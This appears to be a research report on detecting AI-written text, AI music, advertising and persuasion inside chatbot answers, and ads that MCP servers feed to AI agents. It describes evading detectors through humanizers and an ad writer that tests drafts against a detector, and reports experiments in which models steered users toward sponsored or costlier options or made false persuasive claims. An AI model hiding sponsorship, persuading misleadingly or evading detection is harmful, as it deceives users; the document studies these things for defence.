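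A detector gives each text a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

### How accurate are detectors?

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. These included news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. For each passage, four language models wrote a counterpart of similar length and content. The researchers then put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get it past detectors. The ranges below cover the different genres and language models:

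| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% |

Pangram performed very well, but RoBERTa performed too poorly to be useful. RoBERTa is a free detector trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its failure fits the prediction that filters based on wording will need frequent retraining, but it also uses an older method than the other detectors, which may be part of the reason.

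The first two columns make all four detectors look better than they are, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they then tested. For Pangram, that threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A website that receives all kinds of text can't tune the threshold to each genre this way. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, depending on the model. Originality.ai did much worse, missing 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

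About half of the human passages came from old novels, which don't resemble spam. Reviews are a more relevant test, and they were harder for the detectors. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews of fewer than 50 words, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0%. Pangram missed 22% of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that was probably only two misses out of nine, judging by the percentages.

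A service could also decide how many false accusations it will accept and set the threshold to match. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram still missed less than 0.4% of AI text, while Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of it, because it had given some human passages such high scores that it could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

### Rewriting the text

StealthGPT affected GPTZero the most. GPTZero missed 0.5% of GPT-4.1's Amazon reviews before StealthGPT rewrote them and 68% afterward. But rewriting can introduce errors. Jabarian and Imas reprint one example in which StealthGPT added a "recent court loss" to a story about a vote in the North Dakota Senate, and another in which it made up a recommendation from the Mayo Clinic. Such errors would probably matter to a criminal impersonating a bank, though they might not matter to someone filling a content farm.

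Epoch AI tried a method that needs no special tool. It gave three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It also had the models write on the same topics from a short, plain request. The detectors were the versions available in June 2026:

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Style imitations missed |
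|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Scientific writing was the hardest to judge. Each detector missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. Some of these misses were verdicts of "mixed" human and AI writing, which Epoch AI counted as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

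The detectors worked well on text from new models unless someone had asked the models to disguise it. This doesn't refute the prediction about retraining, because the companies had kept updating their detectors, and the GPTZero version tested dated from May 2026. A fair test would run an unchanged 2025 detector on text from 2026 models.

The results fit less well with another prediction, that text detectors would flag too much honest material for services to automatically delete whatever is flagged. Pangram had no false positives among 495 texts in Epoch AI's test, but its true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 wrongly flagged texts in every million honest ones. AI text also made up a far larger share of the material in both studies than it does at many services, and a detector's flags are less reliable when AI text is rare.

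Jabarian and Imas also put the cost of using Pangram at $0.00385 for each AI-written Amazon review it catches. This leaves out the fees for checking human reviews, which a shop would also have to pay because it doesn't know in advance which reviews are human. If 1% of its reviews were AI-written, each one caught would cost about 100 times as much, or 39 cents.

### Who gets wrongly flagged?

Most of the passages wrongly flagged in Epoch AI's test were fiction. Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, two blog passages and one scientific passage. The writers were all well known, and the test included no reviews, e-mails or homework by ordinary people.

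People writing in a second language may be more likely to be wrongly flagged, since they often use common words and simple sentences that a perplexity test can mistake for a machine's. Liang and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Neither of the newer studies reports results for this group separately, so they don't show whether the problem has gone away.

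Other people are flagged correctly but are still harmed, such as someone who writes an honest review and has a language model fix the grammar. Where such help is acceptable, Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict limit on false positives so that the detector is less likely to flag it. But the detector still only estimates whether AI wrote the text, not whether the reviewer bought the product, which is what a review site needs to know.

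### Spam e-mail

AI authorship is an especially poor test for spam in e-mail, because honest businesses also use language models to write newsletters and replies. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that AI was writing 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of messages that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

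The study used messages that Barracuda had already caught, so its figures don't show whether AI-written spam reaches inboxes more often. Testing that would require comparing the share of AI writing in blocked spam with the share in spam that got through. The estimates also depend on a text detector, so its errors affect them.

Mail filters have always had evidence besides a message's wording. They can check whether the sending server had permission to use the sender's domain, the domain's sending history, where the links lead and what the attachments contain. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate their domain and keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

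A language model can reword a message 5,000 times without changing any of these signals. To avoid the limit, a spammer has to spread the messages over more domains, which cost money and start without a good reputation.

### How Deezer filters AI music

Deezer runs its own detector on the tracks it receives instead of waiting for listeners to complain. It labels fully AI-generated music and excludes it from editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. It had labeled and excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement. Deezer also plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results.

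These measures have not slowed the uploads:

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of all new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | More than 34% |
| June 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | More than 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days |

The first row comes from Deezer (2025) and the second from Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*. By these figures, Deezer received about 95,000 tracks a day besides the AI-generated ones on both dates, so nearly all of the growth was in AI music. Deezer's rules may have had little influence because people who upload music in bulk can send the same tracks to its competitors.

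AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, but the filter may not be the reason. New uploads compete with decades of older music, and most new tracks by unknown musicians would get few listeners anyway. The figure also leaves out any AI track that the detector missed. To isolate the filter's effect, we would need to know how often people play similar AI tracks on a service that recommends them, and nobody has published that comparison. Deezer's chief executive told Music Week that nearly half of the people who join from another service have AI tracks in their playlists, but he gave no equivalent figure for existing Deezer users.

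Most of the remaining streams may not involve a listener. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If that share still holds, real listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated, whether a person or an AI made the track. This targets the uploader's income, as closing merchant accounts did with spam sellers, and it works even if the music detector fails.

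Listeners are unlikely to help find the detector's mistakes. In a survey Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music in a test with two AI songs and one human song. If they had to classify all three correctly, people guessing at random would have failed only 87.5% of the time, so many listeners may have assumed that every song was human.

A musician whose work Deezer wrongly labels as AI-generated loses recommendations, and few fans will know what they missed. Wendel gives no false positive rate, but even a rate of 0.1% would mislabel about 95 human tracks a day. Deezer also sells the technology to other companies, so it has an interest in presenting it well.

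### Limiting how much one person can send

A service can also make bulk submission harder without checking whether AI was used. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted such rules for 2027. Its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI as much as they like, but each may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

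These rules can't lead to false accusations of AI use, and they won't go out of date when a new model appears. Authors can't evade them by rewording a paper. But they burden honest people, including productive researchers with a sixth good paper and anyone who finds it hard to speak on camera.

The rules didn't keep submissions down to their old level. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 each, and STOC's public list had 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit of five restrains only the few people who would have submitted more. The public names and the video may matter more, since they put an author's reputation at risk. They would improve the quality of submissions before they reduced the number, and the count of papers doesn't measure quality.

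The limit works at all because researchers, unlike spammers, submit under their real names and want credit for their papers. If Deezer accepted only five tracks a day from each account, uploaders would need 18,000 accounts to deliver the current 90,000 AI tracks a day. Opening those accounts would be easy if a program could do it, but expensive if each one required an identity check.

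## Can a filter spot advertising or persuasion inside a chatbot's answer?

Filters can identify spam from its senders' accounts, domains and payments, but these signals are little use against a chatbot company, because people come to it with questions and read what its model writes. An ordinary hiding rule can remove advertising that the company puts in a separate box, but if the model writes the advertising into the answer, a filter has to detect it from the wording alone.

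### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. It labels each ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't alter its responses. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

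Blockers dealt with these ads within days. Chrome Web Store's *ChatGPT Ad Blocker* lists an extension made only for this purpose. Its version 1.0 dates from 12 February, three days after the test began. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports that its filters blocked the ads "from the outset", and Witt's TechRadar essay puts the reaction time at "hours and days". Adblock Plus and Witt both have an interest in a fast response, but their accounts are plausible because the task was easy. AdGuard's *ChatGPT ads hit the Web* noted that the ads sat outside the reply and carried a label, so any decent blocker could remove them from the web version.

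Ad-Shield's *Ads are new to chatgpt. Can ad blockers remove the ads?* points out that the ads come from ChatGPT's own domain. Ad blockers therefore use rules that hide the ads on the page, but these rules don't stop OpenAI from using the conversation to choose an ad.

Reporting a missed ad is also more awkward in a chatbot than on an ordinary website. Someone who reports an ad on a newspaper's site can send EasyList a link to a public page, but a ChatGPT page contains a private conversation. The new extension removes the chat's content on the user's device before sending a report, but its developer admits that this may not always work accurately.

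Adblock Plus and its sister product AdBlock hid about 25 million ChatGPT ads between 30 April and 17 August 2026. They hid roughly 227,000 a day on average, and about 395,000 a day in the final week. OpenAI was expanding its ads to more countries in those months, which probably explains much of the increase. The count doesn't measure how well the filters work, because it leaves out any ads the filter rules missed.

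The count also leaves out most people who use ChatGPT on a phone. Ghostery's *How to Block Ads on ChatGPT* explains that a browser extension can't control ads in the desktop and mobile apps. OpenAI can therefore avoid ad-blocking extensions without disguising its ads, by persuading people to install the app.

Ad formats are already changing. In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request. OpenAI's help page describes a set of pictures from one advertiser that disappears when the requested image is ready. Filter-list editors may need a new rule for this format, but the ad still has its own label and container.

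Microsoft's Copilot comes closer to a generated native ad. When Adblock Plus tested it, Copilot wrote a sentence related to the user's question and placed it above the sponsored box, under the label "Microsoft Advertising". A model wrote part of the advertising, but a filter could still find it by where it appeared. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists the companies' official positions as of May. Google allowed ads above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Anthropic promised that its chatbot Claude would have no ads and no product placements that the user hadn't asked for.

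OpenAI's promise that ads don't affect answers is hard to check from outside. Adblock Plus found that answers sometimes recommended a competitor of the brand advertised below them, which fits the promise, but it ran only a few sessions.

### Ads inside the answer

A sentence of advertising in a chatbot's answer reaches the browser in the same stream of text as the rest of the answer. The browser makes no request to an ad server and draws no separate box, so neither kind of rule has anything to match. A hiding rule could remove the ad only by removing the whole answer. Adblock Plus concedes on the page for its running count, the *AI Block-O-Meter*, that such ads are "much harder to detect with filter-level data".

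How hard an ad is to filter depends on how the company makes it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model first writes an answer without advertising. Advertisers then compete to place prewritten ads between its paragraphs, and the company inserts them unchanged. The researchers chose this design so that a company could check and label every ad beforehand. It would also help blockers, though the paper doesn't discuss that. The researchers expect an ad's text to stay the same for weeks, so thousands of people would receive the same words, and a list editor could write a rule to block that text.

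Other advertising designs would leave no fixed text for a filter to find. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one, and some researchers have proposed auctions in which advertisers pay to shift those probabilities. Suppose a model would normally recommend one hotel in 40% of its answers and a rival in 30%, and the rival pays to swap those figures. Someone who was recommended the rival couldn't tell whether the payment had made a difference, because the model might have recommended that hotel anyway.

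A company can also instruct its model to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when an instruction nudged them towards it. The paper reports that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This defence needs no detector, and a browser extension could add the request automatically. But the company controls the instructions and reads the request, so it could tell the model to leave the cheaper flight out of the table.

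### Testing seven detectors

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of detectors for generated native ads. It starts from 30,731 answers that four AI search services (Brave Search, Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat) gave to 9,062 questions, mostly about things people buy. Language models had written second versions of 13,996 of these answers, each containing an advertisement. The products and their selling points came from real sponsored search results.

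The researchers trained seven detectors on part of this collection and tested them on 6,220 answers, of which 1,904 (31%) contained ads. They then replaced the ads in the test with new ones to imitate an advertiser trying to avoid detection. The new ads came in four styles. Each ad was either overt or covert, and either appealed to emotion or gave rational reasons such as price or battery life. For covert ads, the researchers told the model to hide that it was promoting something and not to start with giveaway phrases such as "consider" or "for those".

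The researchers also switched from the original ad-writing models, such as GPT-4o, to successors such as GPT-5 mini and Llama 4. (These are no longer new, and current models may write subtler ads.) Covert, rational ads from the newer models were the hardest for most detectors:

| Detector | What it judges | Original ads caught | Covert, rational ads from newer models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Each token in context | 99.8% | 98.9% |
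| BERT | Each token in context | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT | Pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM | Pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet | Pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Support-vector machine | Single sentences | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Random forest | Single sentences | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The first five detectors in the table are small language models that the researchers trained further for this task. The two that judge each token use the whole answer as context, which probably helps them connect a flattering word with a product name several words away. The last two are older, simpler classifiers that respond mostly to vocabulary. The researchers also tried a list of 200 telltale words, the closest method to a keyword rule, but it did worse than every detector in the table.

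Changing the style of the ads reduced detection more than changing the models that wrote them. MiniLM caught 87.1% of the ads when only the ad-writing models were new, and 70.9% when only the style changed, to covert and rational. Overt, emotional ads were the easiest to catch, perhaps because creating a mood takes extra words.

An advertiser can therefore evade the weaker detectors by writing plainer, less noticeable ads. Storey and colleagues expected disguising ads to hurt a website, but disguise might even help advertisers in a chatbot's answers, since the marketing studies that Heineking and colleagues cite suggest that people often respond better to covert advertising.

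ModernBERT's result seriously challenges the prediction that outside filters won't reliably remove paid persuasion from an answer's sentences. The model missed only about 20 of the 1,904 hardest ads. To remove an ad, though, a blocker must also find where it begins and ends. In the covert, rational ads from newer models, ModernBERT correctly marked 69% of the items it had to locate, which were the product, the advertiser and the rest of the ad. A mark counted as wrong if it was off by a single token, so a blocker could do somewhat better in practice. It would still sometimes leave part of an ad behind or cut into the answer.

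The best detectors also need more computing power than some phones have, while the random forest, which would run on almost any device, missed more than half of the covert ads. A blocker could run the best detectors on its own server, but then its users would have to send their conversations to another company.

### What happens when the ad writer can test its ads

All these ads were artificial, as there is no public collection of real generated native ads. A model added each one to an answer that another system had already written, so the detectors may partly have learned to detect signs of the insertion. Those signs would be absent if one model wrote the whole answer to promote a sponsor, a case Heineking and colleagues leave to later work. Their hypothetical advertiser also never saw a detector's verdict.

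Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University gave the ad writer that advantage in *TeamCMU at Touché*. They built an ad writer and a series of detectors and used each to improve the other. Their first detector was about 98% accurate on held-out answers from an earlier version of Heineking's collection but caught only about a third of the ads from their own ad writer, which suggests that high scores on one collection of artificial ads may mean little.

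The team then trained new detectors on harder examples. Some were indirect promotions of real products, and others were neutral descriptions of the same products, so that the detectors couldn't treat every mention of a brand as an ad. The best detector caught 89% to 92% of the writer's ads, depending on how much randomness the writer used.

Next, the ad writer got access to that detector. In one version, it wrote ten drafts of each answer and used the one the detector scored as least likely to contain an ad. In another, the team trained the ad writer on drafts the detector had scored as unlikely to contain one. Detection fell to between 46% and 62%.

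The ten-draft method needs no training, and probability alone explains most of its success. If a detector catches 92% of ads, each draft has an 8% chance of escaping. With ten independent drafts, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, so the detector's catch rate would fall to 43%. The team measured a rate of about 50%. A chatbot company could test drafts this way before sending an answer, while the user's filter can check only the version sent.

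Keeping a detector secret seems to make it harder to evade. The team also entered its ten-draft writer in a contest where the organisers kept their detector secret. The detector caught 86% of that writer's ads, compared with nearly all of a basic writer's and 72% of the most successful team's. Filter lists have always been public, but a blocker that relied on a text detector would have a reason to keep the detector secret. Users would then find it harder to check what the blocker removed and why. Tramèr and colleagues' objection would still apply, because anyone who installed the blocker could test drafts on it.

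The detector with the best combined score in the contest caught 76% of the ads, and 79% of what it flagged was advertising. Kim and colleagues' detector raised fewer false alarms but caught only 48% of the ads. Both are older than Heineking's ModernBERT detector, which nobody seems to have tested against a writer that could practise evading it.

### When ads are rare

The precision figures in these studies come from tests in which ads are common. In Heineking's test, 31% of the answers had one. Suppose instead that a chatbot puts ads in 1% of its answers and each detector's error rates stay the same.

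MiniLM caught 62.7% of the 1,904 covert, rational ads from newer models, or 1,194 of them. Its precision was 96.5%, so it must also have flagged about 43 of the 4,316 answers without ads, which is a false positive rate of 1.0%. Now take 10,000 answers, of which 100 contain ads:

- MiniLM catches 62.7% of the 100 answers with ads, or about 63.
- It wrongly flags 1.0% of the other 9,900, or about 99.
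- Its precision is 63 ÷ (63 + 99), or about 39%.

The same steps give these results for three of the detectors:

| Detector | Precision when 31% of answers have ads | Ads caught per 10,000 answers | Honest answers flagged | Precision when 1% have ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging tokens | 99.5% | 99 | 22 | 82% |
| MiniLM | 96.5% | 63 | 99 | 39% |
| Random forest | 78.0% | 43 | 530 | 7.5% |

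ModernBERT's 82% precision might be good enough for a small warning beside an answer. It is less suitable for deleting text automatically, since nearly one deletion in five would remove something honest. With MiniLM, most warnings would be false.

The one per cent share of answers with hidden ads is only an assumption. If OpenAI keeps its promise not to hide ads in ChatGPT's answers, the share for ChatGPT is zero and every alarm would be false. A user who saw a warning couldn't tell whether the detector had made a mistake or OpenAI had broken its promise.

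The false positive rate could also change. Most of the test questions were about shopping, where honest answers often praise products, so detectors might raise fewer false alarms on questions about homework or cooking. The researchers tested the detectors on newer ads but used the same 4,316 ad-free answers every time, so they didn't measure whether newer chatbots' honest recommendations would set off more false alarms.

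No detector can tell from one answer whether a company paid for a recommendation. But someone who asked the same question thousands of times, before and after a company became a sponsor, could find a change in how often the chatbot named the company. Such an audit could justify a public warning, but it wouldn't identify which answers the payment had changed.

### Do people notice?

EasyList depends on people noticing ads and reporting them. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

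In Adblock Plus' report, Florian Schaub, one of the researchers, suggests this is because a generated ad can make an answer feel more accurate or helpful by pointing to specific products. In the same report, Ines Zelch describes an earlier study in which many people didn't expect advertising in generated text and often failed to notice it. People may become more alert as they learn that chatbots carry ads. But the labelled ads they see now could also lead them to assume that advertising always appears in a box separate from the answer.

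*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgements on 258 conversations from people comparing answers that differed only in the position of the ad. People made these comparisons with and without a "Sponsored" label, and the label shifted their preferences towards ads at the end of the answer. They also tended to like an answer less when its ad was easier to see. The participants knew there was an ad to look for, so the study doesn't measure how many would have noticed it unprompted.

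This gives a company that labels its ads some reason to put them after the answer, where a blocker can easily hide them. Without labels, a company has less reason to keep ads out of the answer itself. Requiring clear labels could therefore help blockers as well as readers.

Newspapers have a similar problem with advertorials, advertisements written to look like articles. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 9% of people recognised advertorials. The researchers visited 450 news sites from three locations over five months and followed the ads they found. About a third of the sites, including CNN and The Guardian, carried ads that led to deceptive advertorials. The law required disclosure, but the advertisers often put it in small or faint print and used harder language than in the surrounding text.

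In a test on 731 pages, every page the researchers' detector flagged was an advertorial, but it found only 60% of the advertorials. The detector looked for features such as fake comment sections and 103 standard phrases from legal disclaimers, then checked the domain's reputation, and flagged a page only if both checks agreed. The roughly 10,000 ads it found led to only 302 domains, few enough for a person to add to a filter list.

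A chatbot's answer offers none of this evidence, because it comes from the same domain as every other answer and needn't contain a comment section or a disclaimer. The study's target was also easier than it might seem. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found the ads with EasyList and uBlock Origin's lists, so someone with an ad blocker would probably never have seen the links to these advertorials. They left out paid articles that a newspaper publishes as part of its own content, which are more like an ad inside an answer.

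### Persuasion without a product

A chatbot can also try to change someone's opinion without mentioning anything for sale. The largest experiments on this are in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). The researchers measured how far people's views moved after a conversation with a model that argued for one side of a political issue. The experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 issues.

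Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy.

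*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found something similar in conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models used few sophisticated psychological techniques and persuaded people mostly with relevant facts and evidence, though some of the facts were wrong.

These results are a problem for a filter that looks for manipulative language. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should build a tram line, and the chatbot has instructions to argue against it. It gives ten true, politely worded facts about costs, delays and failed projects elsewhere, but leaves out the projects that succeeded. That omission makes the answer misleading, yet the answer contains no flattery or threats, and no product name for a token classifier to find.

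The most obvious filter, a fact-checker, could help because the more persuasive models made more false claims. But most of their claims passed the researchers' check, so removing the false ones would leave a shorter argument for the same side. The experiments don't show how much of the persuasive effect would remain.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) makes a legal version of this point, arguing that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy and miss other ways a model's text can steer people. One of its examples is an answer that presents a single view as if everyone agreed with it. To detect this, a filter would have to identify what the answer left out, so it would need its own account of the subject.

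Densely packed facts were what persuaded people, so a filter could instead block answers that make too many claims. But that would remove some of the most useful answers chatbots give, which are full of facts, like a good encyclopaedia article.

### Who would define manipulation?

Researchers have tested whether models can recognise manipulation, but each test depends on its makers' definition of it. *MentalManip*, by Wang and colleagues (2024), contains 4,000 fictional dialogues that people had labelled for techniques such as intimidation or shaming. Leading models of the time identified these poorly, and extra training on related material didn't solve the problem. Newer models may well do better, but the dialogues show one character pressuring another, which is very different from a chatbot politely listing facts.

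*DarkBench*, by Kran and colleagues (2025), uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, flattering the user and encouraging the user to keep chatting. Some of these are easier to define than others. Anyone can check whether a company's chatbot ranks the company's own product first, but the benchmark also tests whether a chatbot presents itself as a person with feelings, which some people want from a companion.

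The European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban depends partly on whether the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A court could examine a company's instructions and hear from the people affected, but a browser filter can examine only the answer, which might mislead one reader and inform another.

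EasyList's editors decide only whether something is an ad, and companies still dispute their decisions. Editors of a list against political manipulation would face such disputes over nearly every entry. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. A filter that held both sides to the same standard of accuracy would flag arguments for right-wing candidates more often, and those candidates' supporters would probably call it biased.

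If users could choose among several competing lists, they might not need to agree on one definition. Users of the Huge AI Blocklist, for example, can choose whether to add its stricter "nuclear" version. But people might choose the list that removes arguments they already dislike, which would make their information more one-sided.

A less ambitious tool could leave the answer unchanged and ask another company's model for the strongest facts on the other side. It wouldn't have to detect manipulation, and its mistakes would add text rather than remove it. But the user would have more to read and would have to share the question with a second company, whose model might have its own slant.

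## What can be filtered when the target is an AI agent?

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel at least reads the answer, but someone who sends an agent to book one may see only the confirmation, and never the ad, flattering description or planted instruction that led the agent to that hotel. People who maintain filters for agents will therefore have very few user complaints to work from.

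### How outside text reaches an agent

An agent combines a language model with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Given a user's request, the model might choose to open a web page. The software then opens the page and adds its text or a screenshot to the model's context, the material the model uses to choose its next action. Anthropic warns that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script the agent encounters could carry malicious instructions.

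Agents also use tools, such as a weather service or a product search. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to call them. Whoever offers the tools runs an MCP server, a program that sends the agent a description of each tool and its inputs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the agent's software calls the tool, and the server's reply goes into the model's context. The server's operator can therefore influence the agent through the description before the model chooses a tool and through the reply afterward.

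Suppose a user asks an agent for headphones, and a shopping server puts a paid product first in its reply, labeled "[Sponsored]". If the model leaves the label out of its answer, the user sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation and has no reason to report it. The agent's log would still contain the label, but few people search a log unless they already suspect something.

### A census of ads for agents

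In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) counted the ads that public MCP servers return. One of its four authors works at Google. The team gathered server addresses from software registries, certificate logs, 41 directories and configuration files on GitHub. Of the 332,130 addresses they tried, 101,363 responded without a login and listed what they offered.

The researchers then sent invented queries to 355,460 tools that appeared to read information without changing anything, and got usable results from 79,892 servers. Language models checked the suspicious results against a written definition, which counted an item as an ad only if there was a sign of payment, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate link. An affiliate link earns the operator a commission when someone buys.

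The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 of the open endpoints, or 0.57%. Of these, 495 declared advertising in their descriptions, 226 returned ads, and 142 did both. The researchers checked only samples of the servers with weak or no signs of advertising. After allowing for the unchecked ones, they estimated that 0.56% of servers return ads. Ads were rarer in packages, the MCP servers that people install on their own computers, with 52 cases among 122,656.

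The real share could be higher, because 159,724 endpoints required credentials and the researchers could not see what those servers show their customers. They also sent each tool only a few queries, and the ads often depended on the query. In a test of 171 tools, they measured the overlap between two replies as the number of ads in both divided by the number in either. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, for instance by asking to buy the item online, lowered it by 0.40. A list editor who tried one query and saw no ad could easily miss ads that appear for other queries.

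On the web, a few networks supply ads to thousands of sites, so one rule can block ads on many of them. The researchers found 173 ad networks that target agents, but only 10 servers named one in their metadata. Operators inserted at least 54% of the ads themselves. The researchers couldn't tell who inserted another 42%, so the networks' share may be larger than it looks.

Few of the ads disclosed much to the agent:

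| What the ad disclosed | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A "Sponsored" or similar label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Why the server selected it | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

A blocker that relied on the sponsored label would miss more than nine in ten of these ads, a much larger share than Storey's blocker would have missed on news sites by looking for the AdChoices icon.

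### Why EasyList matches so few of them

Pouryousef and colleagues checked the hosts that 6,499 ad links point to against EasyList as it stood on 11 November 2026. EasyList matched 292 of the links, or 4.5%, and EasyPrivacy matched 13%.

The main reason is the host each link points to first. About 41% of the links went to a redirect on the operator's own host, with an address like `operator.com/go/abc123` that hides the destination. Another 27% went straight to a merchant. A list that filters by host could stop these links only by blocking the operator's whole service or the merchant's whole shop. Websites that serve tracking scripts from their own domains cause the same problem.

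The 4.5% figure is a poor measure of how well EasyList's editors do their job, because they write rules mainly to stop a browser from fetching ads. Here the ad has already arrived as text, and the link only leads to a page someone might visit next. The comparison also used only hosts, while many EasyList rules match other parts of an address.

A narrower rule such as `||operator.com/go/` would block the redirects and leave the rest of the operator's service working. But filter lists would need a separate rule for each operator, and an operator could evade its rule by renaming the folder. Some operators also route ordinary search results through such redirects to earn a commission, so the rule would also block links the user wanted.

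Software could flag affiliate links without blocking them. About 42% of the links contained a recognisable affiliate parameter, such as the `tag=` that Amazon uses, and 1,353 of these went directly to a merchant. A filter could delete the parameter from those links, which should cancel the commission and leave the links working. But the product would still appear wherever the operator had placed it.

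### What sways an agent's choice?

Advertising to agents would matter less if they chose only on price and quality. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested whether they do, using a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, tags, prices and ratings, then recorded which product each of three models bought.

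They fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each feature a coefficient β. Adding the feature multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by e^β. For GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" tag had a coefficient of −0.248, so it multiplied the odds by e^−0.248, or about 0.78. A product that GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag lowers the odds to 0.087, a probability of 8.0%.

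The table gives the new probability for a product that starts at 10%. The last two rows apply the same calculation to the paper's coefficients:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
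| Same move, with a "Sponsored" tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

A seller who pays for a place in the top row therefore gains a lot with two of the models, even if the placement is honestly labeled, and very little with the third. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced its effect, and position still mattered when they received plain data instead of a web page.

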